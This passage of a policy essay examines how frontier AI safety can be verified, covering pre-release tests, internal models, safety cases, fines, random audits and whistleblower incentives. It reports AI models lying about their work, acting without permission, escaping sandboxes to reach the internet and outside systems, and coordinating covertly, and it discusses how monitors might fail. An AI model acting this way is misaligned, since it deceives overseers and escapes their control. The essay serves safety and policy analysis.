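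METR still concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and would not enable fully automated AI research. That may well be right, but METR based its conclusion on the long-term trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI itself had supplied.

Tests before release can also find serious problems. OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September. In a Wall Street Journal interview quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the company's head of safety systems said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two areas: it was more often dishonest about what it had or had not done, and it continued with tasks without asking for permission.

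Comparing a model with its predecessor is easier than deciding whether it is safe, because many flaws in the test affect both models equally. The comparison would mislead if the newer model were better at recognising tests. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to act on the result. Altman treated the decision as normal because the model would not have been good for users. The case is therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do about a flaw that customers did not mind.

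### Models that nobody releases

A check before release does not cover models that the developer uses only internally. Staff may give such a model wide access to company code, internal messages and computing systems, and may let it launch training runs. If it helps build the next public model, its faults can also affect that model, even if the public model passes its tests.

The laws are unclear about when they cover internal use. Kwon and Casper note that California's and New York's laws mention it but leave key terms such as "extensively" undefined. The EU's AI Act appears to cover models that a company puts into service for its own use, but exempts systems built solely for scientific research. Under the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the regulator could enforce the rules only after a developer released a system outside the company.

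Two OpenAI frameworks treat unreleased models differently. The *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level of capability, whether or not the company plans to release it. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which addresses California's law and the EU's rules, covers internal models only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model gets around oversight. An auditor who checked compliance with only the second framework could miss a breach of the first.

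Internal use can also reveal problems that tests have missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work on its own for very long periods. When a limited group of staff used it under monitoring, it misbehaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had not captured. Each step could look acceptable even though the steps together led to something nobody would have approved. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures and added a monitor that follows each task from start to finish.

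OpenAI then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged what they missed to be low in severity. The company acknowledges that the replays did not perfectly reproduce the original situations. The replays also tested failures OpenAI already knew about, so they are weaker evidence of how well the safeguards would catch new ones.

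### When the test reaches real systems

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 happened while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models under reduced safeguards, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The models got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. A research model that OpenAI used only internally was the main cause.

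Testers often reduce a model's safeguards to learn what it could do without them. This makes the model more dangerous during the test, so a law that required more testing of dangerous abilities could increase the danger unless it also required someone to check the containment first.

Such a check could have found warning signs at OpenAI. The company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). CyberScoop reports that the behaviour emerged more than two months before the attack, and that OpenAI concluded the models' conduct was as much to blame as its security.

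Other cases from 2026 suggest that this was not just bad luck. During an internal evaluation, OpenAI's long-running model got past its restrictions and posted its work on a public website, although it had been told to share it only within the company. It had spent an hour looking for a way out, whereas earlier models gave up. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other people had already seen the idea, and six later record-setting entries in a public contest cited it. The idea was harmless, but OpenAI could not have recalled a dangerous one either. Anthropic has also found evidence that its models broke into real systems during evaluations.

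On 20 September an OpenAI model that was still in training reached the internet from an environment meant to be isolated. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began investigating three minutes later, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. OpenAI stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days.

OpenAI also ran its improved monitoring on a simulation of the July attack. It says the system would have raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the first escape and more than 30 hours before the breach of Hugging Face. But engineers built the improved system after studying that attack, so it ought to detect it. The September case is better evidence because the escape was new, although the model had reached the internet before anyone intervened.

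Early checks raise computing costs and slow research. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models, and that tighter security has significantly delayed OpenAI's research. In August the company was also holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until it had more evidence that the models behaved well.

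OpenAI now says it should train frontier models without live internet access. It also has its strongest models attack the barriers around them to test whether the barriers hold. The test is sensible but needs a second barrier in case the first fails. OpenAI writes in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that the risks of developing and testing models internally grow as the models become more capable.

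### Changes, users and unknown risks

Brundage and colleagues propose that findings expire when a system changes, but this requires someone to notice the change and judge whether it matters. Kwon and Casper point out that under the EU's rules, the developer decides which changes are material enough to need a new assessment. Internal models are even harder to track because they have no release dates. If a company changed one every week and an outsider examined it once a quarter, twelve of every thirteen versions would go unexamined.

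Some harms depend on who uses the model as well as on what it does. Suppose a chatbot seriously harms 1 in 10,000 ordinary users and 1 in 50 users already in a mental health crisis. In a trial where 1% of users are in crisis, it harms about 3 in 10,000 users. If it then becomes popular with people seeking comfort, and 10% of its users are in crisis, it harms about 21 in 10,000. The rate of harm is seven times higher, even though the trial was conducted honestly and the model has not changed. A limited release can reveal such effects only if the first users resemble the later ones.

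A verifier also cannot measure a danger that nobody has thought to test for. After its experience with the long-running model, OpenAI wrote that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior." The agents in the Hugging Face attack worked together through channels they were not supposed to have, and a test that runs one agent at a time cannot show what many agents will do together.

In *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026) argues that making release conditional on safety tests is unlikely to work, because the risks are too varied, people can use a model in too many ways, and the technology moves too fast. Koonin, a physicist at the Hoover Institution and a former under secretary at the US Department of Energy, would instead require developers to keep detailed records of capabilities, test findings and incidents, which a government body could read in confidence. As with bank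 supervision, the government could require a company to fix problems before they became crises.

Much of his argument concerns the rest of the world. Inspectors can find the large plants and rare materials that a nuclear programme needs, but someone can copy a model in seconds. He adds that a developer that disliked its supervisor could move abroad, and that a determined person needs only "a credit card and a cloud account" to build a capable system. This last point is more convincing for modest models than for frontier ones, because frontier developers spend so much on computing.

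Koonin's records would be useful, but they don't replace tests, since most of what a developer could write down about its model's dangers comes from testing it. He concedes in a footnote that documentation rules can turn into "compliance theater". His argument shows why a regulator should not treat a pass as a guarantee, but it doesn't justify ignoring a failure such as GPT-6.1 Astra's.

### What a verifier can check early

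Before training begins, a verifier can confirm that the training cluster has no route to the internet, that only named people can copy the model weights, and that somebody has the authority to stop a run. These facts concern the company and its equipment, so a model cannot change them by behaving well during the inspection. The verifier can't prove that a model has no dangerous tendency, since it is easier to show that something exists than that it doesn't.

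Verifiers can also test many safeguards directly. OpenAI has a system that is supposed to halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a stop order, according to the Chinese technology site ITHome. A verifier can give the order and time the response. Under OpenAI's rules, staff are also expected to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. A verifier could send a realistic false alert unannounced at night and see what staff do. That would test for the weakness Axios describes, in which people did not act on warnings.

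Sampling limits what such drills can prove, as it does with tests of models. If staff respond correctly in all ten drills, the true share of alerts they would mishandle could still be as high as 26%. Lowering that bound to 5% would take 59 successful drills. But a company can run 59 drills more easily than 3 billion tests, and it can correct a slow response before the next training run.

An auditor can confirm that a safeguard exists without learning whether it is strong enough. An auditor who visited OpenAI in June could have confirmed that it had controls to isolate its test environments, but the models got past them in July. To test the controls' strength, the auditor would have needed to attack them, preferably with the help of a model about as capable as the one being contained, because controls that stopped last year's model may not stop one that spends an hour looking for a way past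 them.

### The case for safety cases

A safety case combines these pieces of evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries such as nuclear power and aviation have long used such arguments. A safety case has to explain why the steps a company has taken make the system safe enough, not just confirm that the company took them, as a checklist does.

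*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers explain in a safety case why they consider a system safe enough to develop or deploy. The same year, Anthropic published sketches of what the arguments might look like. Anthropic thought a mathematical guarantee was probably infeasible and that a good safety case would ideally put an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. A complete safety case could run to hundreds of pages.

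A developer might claim that a training run has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to an attack on outside systems. It estimates that the model has a 1% chance of escaping its environment and that monitoring has a 5% chance of failing to stop it. Multiplying these gives 1 in 2,000, which is within the claimed limit, if the two failures are unrelated. If half of all escapes gave the model a way to disable the monitoring, monitoring would fail in 52.5% of escapes, and the chance of an attack would be about 1 in 190.

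A verifier who saw only the test results for the two safeguards might not notice the assumption that an escaped model could not reach the monitoring system. In a safety case, the developer has to write this assumption down, so a critic can ask for evidence of it.

In September, OpenAI proposed safety cases for training as well as release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" because each new level of AI ability brings complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines do not cover how developers use a model after this training, though OpenAI says it now also requires a safety review before a model is used internally or released externally.

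Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the proposed procedure:

- Someone from another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer it.
- Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
- Auditors get enough access to check the claims.
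- If a new problem undermines the argument, such as a security flaw, the company has a plan ready to pause all the affected training.

The reason to do this before training is that no check at release would have caught the escapes of July and September. A safety case written before training has to rely on the barriers, the monitoring and the people who respond to alarms, because there is no finished model to test. These are also the things a verifier can check best. Smaller training runs and early versions of the model can supply some evidence about its likely behaviour.

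The main weakness is that the developer writes the safety case, and under OpenAI's procedure the company's own employees write the dissent and hold the vetoes. These employees may share the company's optimism or its wish to keep up with rivals. A verifier or regulator would at least have a definite argument to challenge. But if nobody outside the company could stop the run, a poor safety case would delay it only if someone inside was willing to stop it.

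### Checking before harm or after it

Checking every model before release costs money even when nothing is wrong. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 100 models reach the market in a year and 10 are unsafe. Testing costs $2 million per model, or $200 million in total. The test also wrongly holds back 9 safe models, and each delay costs society $200 million, which brings the total to $2 billion. In return, the test stops 8 unsafe models. Testing is therefore worthwhile if each of those models would otherwise have done more than $250 million of harm before anyone withdrew it. If evaluation awareness halved the detection rate, the test would stop only 4 unsafe models, and the harm needed to justify testing would rise to $500 million per model.

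For small harms that a company can undo, it may take fewer resources to wait and deal with the few models that cause trouble. A model that could help start a pandemic is worth checking before release, even with a rather poor test.

Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2024), in *Regulating Algorithms*, analyze the economics of when to regulate automated decisions such as lending. They distinguish rules that apply before training, such as a ban on a lender using certain data, from rules that apply to the trained model before use and rules that apply to the results afterwards.

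If a regulator sets rules before training, they will be rigid because it has to write them without seeing what the company will build. Rules about results are blunt, since results depend partly on luck. Two lenders may use equally sound models, but a large employer may close where one of them operates, causing its borrowers to default. A regulator that judges only by defaults would punish that lender for bad luck. Gillis and colleagues therefore see most promise in rules about the trained model itself, which a regulator can inspect before it is used. A regulator cannot inspect all of a human loan officer's future decisions in advance.

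This advantage is smaller for frontier AI. A regulator can run a credit model on a million past applications and see whom the model would have refused. Nobody can list all the requests a general-purpose model will receive or read its rule for answering them, so the regulator again has to rely on a sample. Gillis and colleagues also accept that if inspecting models is expensive enough, a regulator with little money may do better by judging results, even though results depend partly on luck.

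Rules written in advance suit the training of frontier models better than they suit lending, because the dangers of the training run itself depend less on how the finished model turns out. A ban on live internet access during training is rigid, but the developer can follow it and an inspector can check it without knowing what the model will be able to do.

Gillis and colleagues also distinguish the stage a rule applies to from when someone checks compliance. A regulator could require adequate testing before release but examine that testing only if something later went wrong. It would then pay for a few investigations instead of a hundred. It could also judge whether the developer's decision was reasonable given what it knew at the time, so a careful company would not be penalized for bad luck.

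An investigation after an incident works only if the developer has kept an exact copy of the model it released, the test results, and the records of who approved them. OpenAI's guidelines recommend keeping transcripts of what AI agents do in storage that nobody can overwrite, which would let an investigator reconstruct an incident months later. Such an investigation cannot prevent the first disaster, and it makes developers careful beforehand only if they expect to lose more from a bad finding than they gained by cutting corners.

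## Whether penalties are large enough to make honesty pay

A developer deciding whether to break a rule can compare what it would gain with what it would expect to lose. Let *G* be the gain, *F* the fine, *d* the probability that the regulator catches a violator, and *f* the probability that it wrongly fines a developer that complied. Breaking the rule is worth *G* − *dF* on average. Complying is worth −*fF*, because even an innocent company may have to pay. Compliance therefore pays when

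(*d* − *f*)*F* ≥ *G*.

The deterrent is the fine multiplied by the difference between the share of violators caught and the share of compliant companies wrongly fined. Suppose skipping a round of tests saves a developer $40 million and the fine is $100 million. If the regulator catches half of all violators and wrongly fines 5% of compliant companies, the deterrent is $45 million and the developer runs the tests. If the regulator catches only 40%, the deterrent falls to $35 million and the developer skips them. The deterrent also falls to $35 million if the regulator still catches half but wrongly fines 15%, because each percentage point of wrongful fines weakens it as much as a percentage point of missed violations.

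### Fines in American and European law

Under the FRONTIER Act, the bill before Congress that would license verifiers, the maximum fine for most breaches is $1 million per violation. Each day counts as a separate violation, so a breach that lasted a year could cost $365 million. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine a developer of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. A second American bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to maintain the ability to shut their systems down. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports fines under that bill of up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order.

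The table applies these rules to a developer with revenue of $65 billion a year, or about $178 million a day. It assumes that *d* is 50% and *f* is 5%, which are guesses.

| Breach | Maximum fine | Deterrent | Time to earn that much revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, not registering for a year | $3.65 million | $1.6 million | 13 minutes |
| FRONTIER Act, most other breaches, for a year | $365 million | $164 million | 22 hours |
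| AI Kill Switch Act, for a year | $730 million | $329 million | 1.8 days |
| EU AI Act | $1.95 billion | $878 million | 4.9 days |

The last column makes the fines look weaker than they are, because a company weighs a fine against the profit from breaking the rule rather than its whole revenue. Suppose the developer in the earlier example, whose model earns $10 billion a year, breaks a rule to launch it 30 days sooner. The head start brings in about $820 million. If all of that were profit, the FRONTIER Act's deterrent would be a fifth of what was needed, and the EU's would be just enough. If only a fifth were profit, the FRONTIER Act's deterrent would almost exactly cancel the gain.

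Fines also add up across violations. If the early launch broke five duties for a year, the deterrent under the FRONTIER Act would be about $820 million. But daily fines do little to deter a short breach. A developer that launched a model ten days before publishing the required safety report could owe at most $10 million for the delay, even if the regulator was certain to notice.

A fixed fine also falls more heavily on smaller companies. For a company that only just counts as large under the bill, with $50 million of revenue in three years, $365 million is about seven times that revenue. The EU's percentage fine adjusts to the size of the company.

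The bill that the U.S. House of Representatives published mostly fines developers for procedural violations. A very large developer would be fined for failing to hire an IVO, refusing it access, missing a deadline or misleading the government about its findings. A developer would also be fined for breaking its own framework. No fine applies simply because a model is more dangerous than the bill's standard allows. IVOs may not knowingly mislead anyone in their reports, but the fines in that part of the bill apply only to developers.

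These amounts may change because Trahan is revising the bill. By late November she had published an outline but not the text, according to Broadband Breakfast. If stricter state laws stay in force, as she proposes, one failure could lead to both state and federal fines.

### Suspensions and prison

Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that defied an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model could owe up to $10 million a day. A model that customers were still using would be hard to hide, so *d* would be close to 1. But $10 million is less than 6% of what the developer in the table earns in a day.

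Other penalties would matter more. Once the government showed a violation, a court would have to order the developer to comply, without the usual proof of irreparable harm. Anyone who wilfully broke an emergency order, or directed others to break it, could go to prison for up to ten years. Executives cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders, and the threat of prison, unlike that of a fine, still deters them when the company has little money left.

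Suspending a model can also cost the developer far more than a fine. A 30-day suspension of the $10 billion model would cost about $820 million in revenue. At the same probabilities, the expected loss is $370 million, more than twice that from a year of ordinary daily fines. However, officials may hesitate to suspend a product that millions of people use, and if they rarely do so, *d* is low.

Penalties can't deter conduct that the law doesn't cover. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, an incident counts only if it happens outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill might therefore not cover an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test.

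### Checking some claims instead of all

Raising *d* usually costs money because someone has to do more checking. Robert Townsend's *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (1979) shows how to reduce this cost. In its model, one party to a contract knows how much it has earned, and the other can find out only by paying for an inspection. As with audits of companies that claim high costs, inspections are needed only for claims that a party could profit from making falsely, which here are claims of low earnings. Townsend also showed that inspecting these claims at random can be better than inspecting all of them.

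Suppose nine developers each release four models a year, and a model with dangerous capabilities needs safeguards that cost $20 million. The developers report that 12 of the 36 models are dangerous. The regulator can accept those 12 reports because a developer gains nothing by falsely calling a model dangerous. Falsely calling a model harmless saves the developer $20 million. If audits always reveal the truth and the fine is $100 million, the regulator has to audit only a fifth of the 24 models reported as harmless to make lying unprofitable. At $2 million per audit, that costs about $10 million a year, compared with $72 million for auditing every model.

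If an audit exposes only half of false claims, the regulator has to audit 40% of all claims to deter lying. If the fine is also cut to $30 million, even auditing every claim is not enough, because a company that lies saves $20 million and expects to lose $15 million.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies how an authority should divide its audits when some lies pay better than others. Its main example is an American benefits programme whose applicants must own less than $2,000 in countable assets. The authority announces an audit rate for each kind of claim, and people who lie choose whichever lie pays best. The authority should therefore audit the more profitable claims more often, so that no lie is much more attractive than the rest. If the fine were $100 million, a false claim that saves a developer $20 million would need a 20% audit rate to cancel the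 expected gain, and one that saves $60 million would need 60%. If the two claims were equally common, auditing both at 40% would take the same number of audits, but a developer that lied about the bigger one would still come out $20 million ahead on average.

A fine that rises with the gain avoids this problem. Das and colleagues report that China fines unlicensed exporters five to ten times their illegal turnover. If a fine is ten times the gain, catching one violator in ten is enough to cancel out the gain on average, however large it is. But turnover appears in a company's accounts, and a regulator would find it much harder to work out what a developer saved by cutting a test short.

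Random audits deter lies but not honest mistakes. A developer that sincerely but wrongly believes its model is harmless makes the same claim as a liar, and the regulator accepts that claim unchecked four times in five at a 20% audit rate. Random audits are therefore better suited to checking routine duties, such as keeping records, than to checking for the most dangerous abilities.

### When a higher fine means fewer inspections

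These calculations assume that the regulator checks as often as it said it would. Economists use inspection games to study inspectors who decide each time whether a check is worth the effort.

Suppose an inspection costs the inspector $2 million and catching a violation is worth $10 million to it. A developer gains $20 million by breaking the rule, and the fine is $100 million. If developers always complied, the inspector would save money by not inspecting, and developers would then start to break the rule. The two sides are in balance, meaning neither can do better by changing its behaviour, only when the inspector checks 20% of the time and developers break the rule 20% of the time.

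| Change | Inspections | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% |
| Fine rises to $200 million | 10% | 20% |
| An inspection costs $1 million | 20% | 10% |
| A catch is worth $20 million to the inspector | 20% | 10% |
| Each inspection that finds nothing costs the inspector $2 million more | 20% | 33% |

Doubling the fine halves the number of inspections but does not change the number of violations. An inspection becomes worth its cost when the violation rate reaches 20%, regardless of the fine. To reduce violations, the government has to make inspections cheaper or reward the inspector more for finding a violation. The last row shows the effect of embarrassing or suing an inspector that finds nothing.

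In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) derive a formula with the same property for a pair of AI models, one that solves problems and one that audits the answers. They start from the economist Gary Becker's 1968 theory that offenders weigh their gain against the chance and severity of punishment. Because the two models keep reacting to each other without settling down, Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards throughout training. In tests on programming problems, this cut false answers by as much as 52%. A legislature cannot revise its fines that often, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the remedy would work on companies.

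Das and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that higher penalties or cheaper audits can only help, because they assume an authority that commits to an audit rate in advance and keeps to it even when everyone is honest. A law can create this commitment by fixing a minimum number of checks. The FRONTIER Act sets a minimum for IVOs' assessments but not for the government's repeat checks of those assessments, so if Congress raised the fines, a later administration might do fewer repeat checks.

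### A weak rule that makes products less safe

A safety rule can reduce safety even when everyone obeys it, if it is too weak and applies to the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, model a generalist that builds a general-purpose AI system and a specialist that adapts it for a use such as medical screening. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. The generalist first decides how much safety to add, and the specialist then decides how much more to add. The regulator sets a minimum safety level for the finished product and penalises breaches so strictly that the specialist either meets the minimum or leaves the market.

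In the simplest version, revenue equals the final level of safety, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Suppose the companies split the revenue equally. Without regulation, each adds 0.25, because beyond that point more safety costs a company more than its half of the extra revenue. The product's final level of safety is 0.50, and each company earns 0.1875.

If the regulator requires 0.49 from the specialist alone, the generalist can stop spending on safety, because the specialist has to reach 0.49 anyway. The generalist's profit rises to 0.245, while the specialist's falls to about 0.005, barely enough to keep it in business. The product is slightly less safe than it would be without the rule, and a lower minimum can reduce safety further.

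| Minimum for the specialist | Safety added by the generalist | Safety of the product |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.60 |

A minimum safety level of 0.30 changes nothing, because the generalist would lose too much revenue by letting safety fall that far. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, there is always a minimum below the unregulated level that backfires if both companies get a share of the revenue.

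Rules for both companies work better. If the generalist must reach 0.5 and the finished product 1.0, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both companies would have liked this outcome from the start, but neither could trust the other to do its part. Laufer and colleagues suggest this may be why some companies call for regulation.

The result depends on customers paying for safety. That is plausible for a medical chatbot that gives reliable advice, but buyers have little reason to pay extra for an AI system that refuses to help terrorists. If safety earned no revenue, the companies in the model would add no safety without regulation, so even a weak rule could not make matters worse. The model also leaves out the detection of violations because nobody in it breaks the rule.

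The American and European rules for frontier models apply to the generalist, so this kind of backfiring is not an objection to them. The danger comes more from how laws divide responsibility between developers and the businesses that use AI. As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would restrict state rules for developers but still let states regulate those businesses. If the federal minimum for developers were low, strict state rules for businesses could give developers a reason to leave some safety work to their customers.

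### How companies respond to larger fines

Raising the fine costs the government almost nothing, unlike adding inspections, but a drawback is that it gives violators more reason to hide. Suppose a developer could spend $10 million on concealment and cut its chance of being caught from 50% to 30%. With a fine of $40 million, concealment would reduce its expected fine by only $8 million, which is less than the concealment costs. With a fine of $365 million, the reduction would be $73 million, so the developer would gain by concealing. The deterrent from the larger fine would then be about $101 million instead of $164 million, which is still far more than the $18 million deterrent from the smaller fine.

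The easiest way for a developer to conceal problems is not to look for them. The FRONTIER Act bans false statements in a developer's safety reports only if the developer makes them knowingly, and it excuses reasonable statements made in good faith. This lowers *f*, because companies are not penalized for honest mistakes. But it also means a developer can have fewer bad results to report by testing less, so somebody has to check that the testing was adequate.

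Larger fines can also discourage companies from coming forward. The bill requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Suppose a developer misses the deadline and thinks there is a 50% chance that the government will discover the incident after a year, when the fine will have reached about $365 million. Its expected fine for staying silent is about $182 million. Confessing after 100 days is cheaper, because the developer would owe at most about $100 million. After roughly six months, silence becomes cheaper, and the fine gives the developer a reason to keep hiding the incident.

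A guaranteed discount on fines for companies that report themselves would fix this. The bill sets only maximum fines, so a court could be lenient, but developers could not count on leniency. Much of what the public knows about the incidents of 2026 came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own reports, and a regulator that relied on large fines without discounts might learn less.

Finally, some companies may leave, because even a developer that complies expects to lose *fF*, which is $18 million a year with *f* at 5% and a fine of $365 million. This would barely affect the largest developers, but a much smaller one might close or avoid the country. Reducing *f*, for example through a quick appeal to a second verifier, would lower this cost and strengthen the deterrent.

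### Whistleblowers

Employees who report violations can raise the detection rate, *d*, without more inspections. This matters most when detection is poor. If the regulator catches only 10% of violators and wrongly fines 5% of compliant companies, a $365 million fine makes a violator's expected fine $18 million higher than a compliant company's. If tips from employees raise detection to 20%, that difference triples to $55 million. Congress could get the same effect by tripling the fine, but compliant developers would then expect to lose three times as much through wrongful fines.

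Speaking up can cost employees a lot of money. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how Daniel Kokotajlo, an OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in vested equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help them. Those laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and the risks that worried the signatories were not yet illegal.

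The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would partly close this gap. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), it would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a security weakness, a breach of federal law, or a company's failure to respond to a specific danger to public safety. They would only need a reasonable belief that the problem existed. Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate in September 2026, but it was still pending in November.

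The FRONTIER Act contains no whistleblower protections, although an earlier draft by the same sponsors did. *Congress moves at tech pace* calls the omission odd, because the bill would create a confidential channel for the public, including employees, to report serious incidents. The government must review every report from a developer, but it only "may review" reports from the public. A separate bill that Trahan introduced with two colleagues in October would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, according to the Office of Rep. Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026).

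Protection from dismissal may not be enough for someone who could lose a career in a small industry. If an employee would lose $2 million by reporting a violation and thinks the report has a 20% chance of leading to a fine, a reward would have to exceed $10 million to make up for that loss. The *Stop Stealing Our Chips Act*, a bill on smuggled AI chips summarised on congress.wiki, would put 10% to 30% of the fines collected into a fund for awards and administration. A fine of $365 million would add $36.5 million to $110 million to the fund, so the violator's money would be enough to cover such a reward.

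The US Justice Department's new programme for reporting fraud against government healthcare and benefit programmes pays only $10,000 to $30,000 per tip. Arnold & Porter's *WHIP-ing Up New Fraud Referrals* (2026) notes that information from compliance staff and outside auditors generally does not qualify. Copying that rule for AI would exclude many of the people best placed to notice a violation. However, the rule has a purpose, because an auditor who could earn millions from a private tip might leave a problem out of the official report. A regulator could instead make auditors eligible only if they had already reported the problem through the normal route and nobody had acted on it.

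The Justice Department pays whistleblowers when prosecutors bring charges, before any court has ruled on guilt. The law firm Benesch objects in *Cash At Indictment* (2026) that this rewards unproven accusations. If such rewards raised *d* and *f* by the same amount, the deterrent would not change and compliant developers would expect to pay more. Paying only after a court or regulator has confirmed the violation avoids this problem, but an employee who has lost a salary may then wait years for the money.
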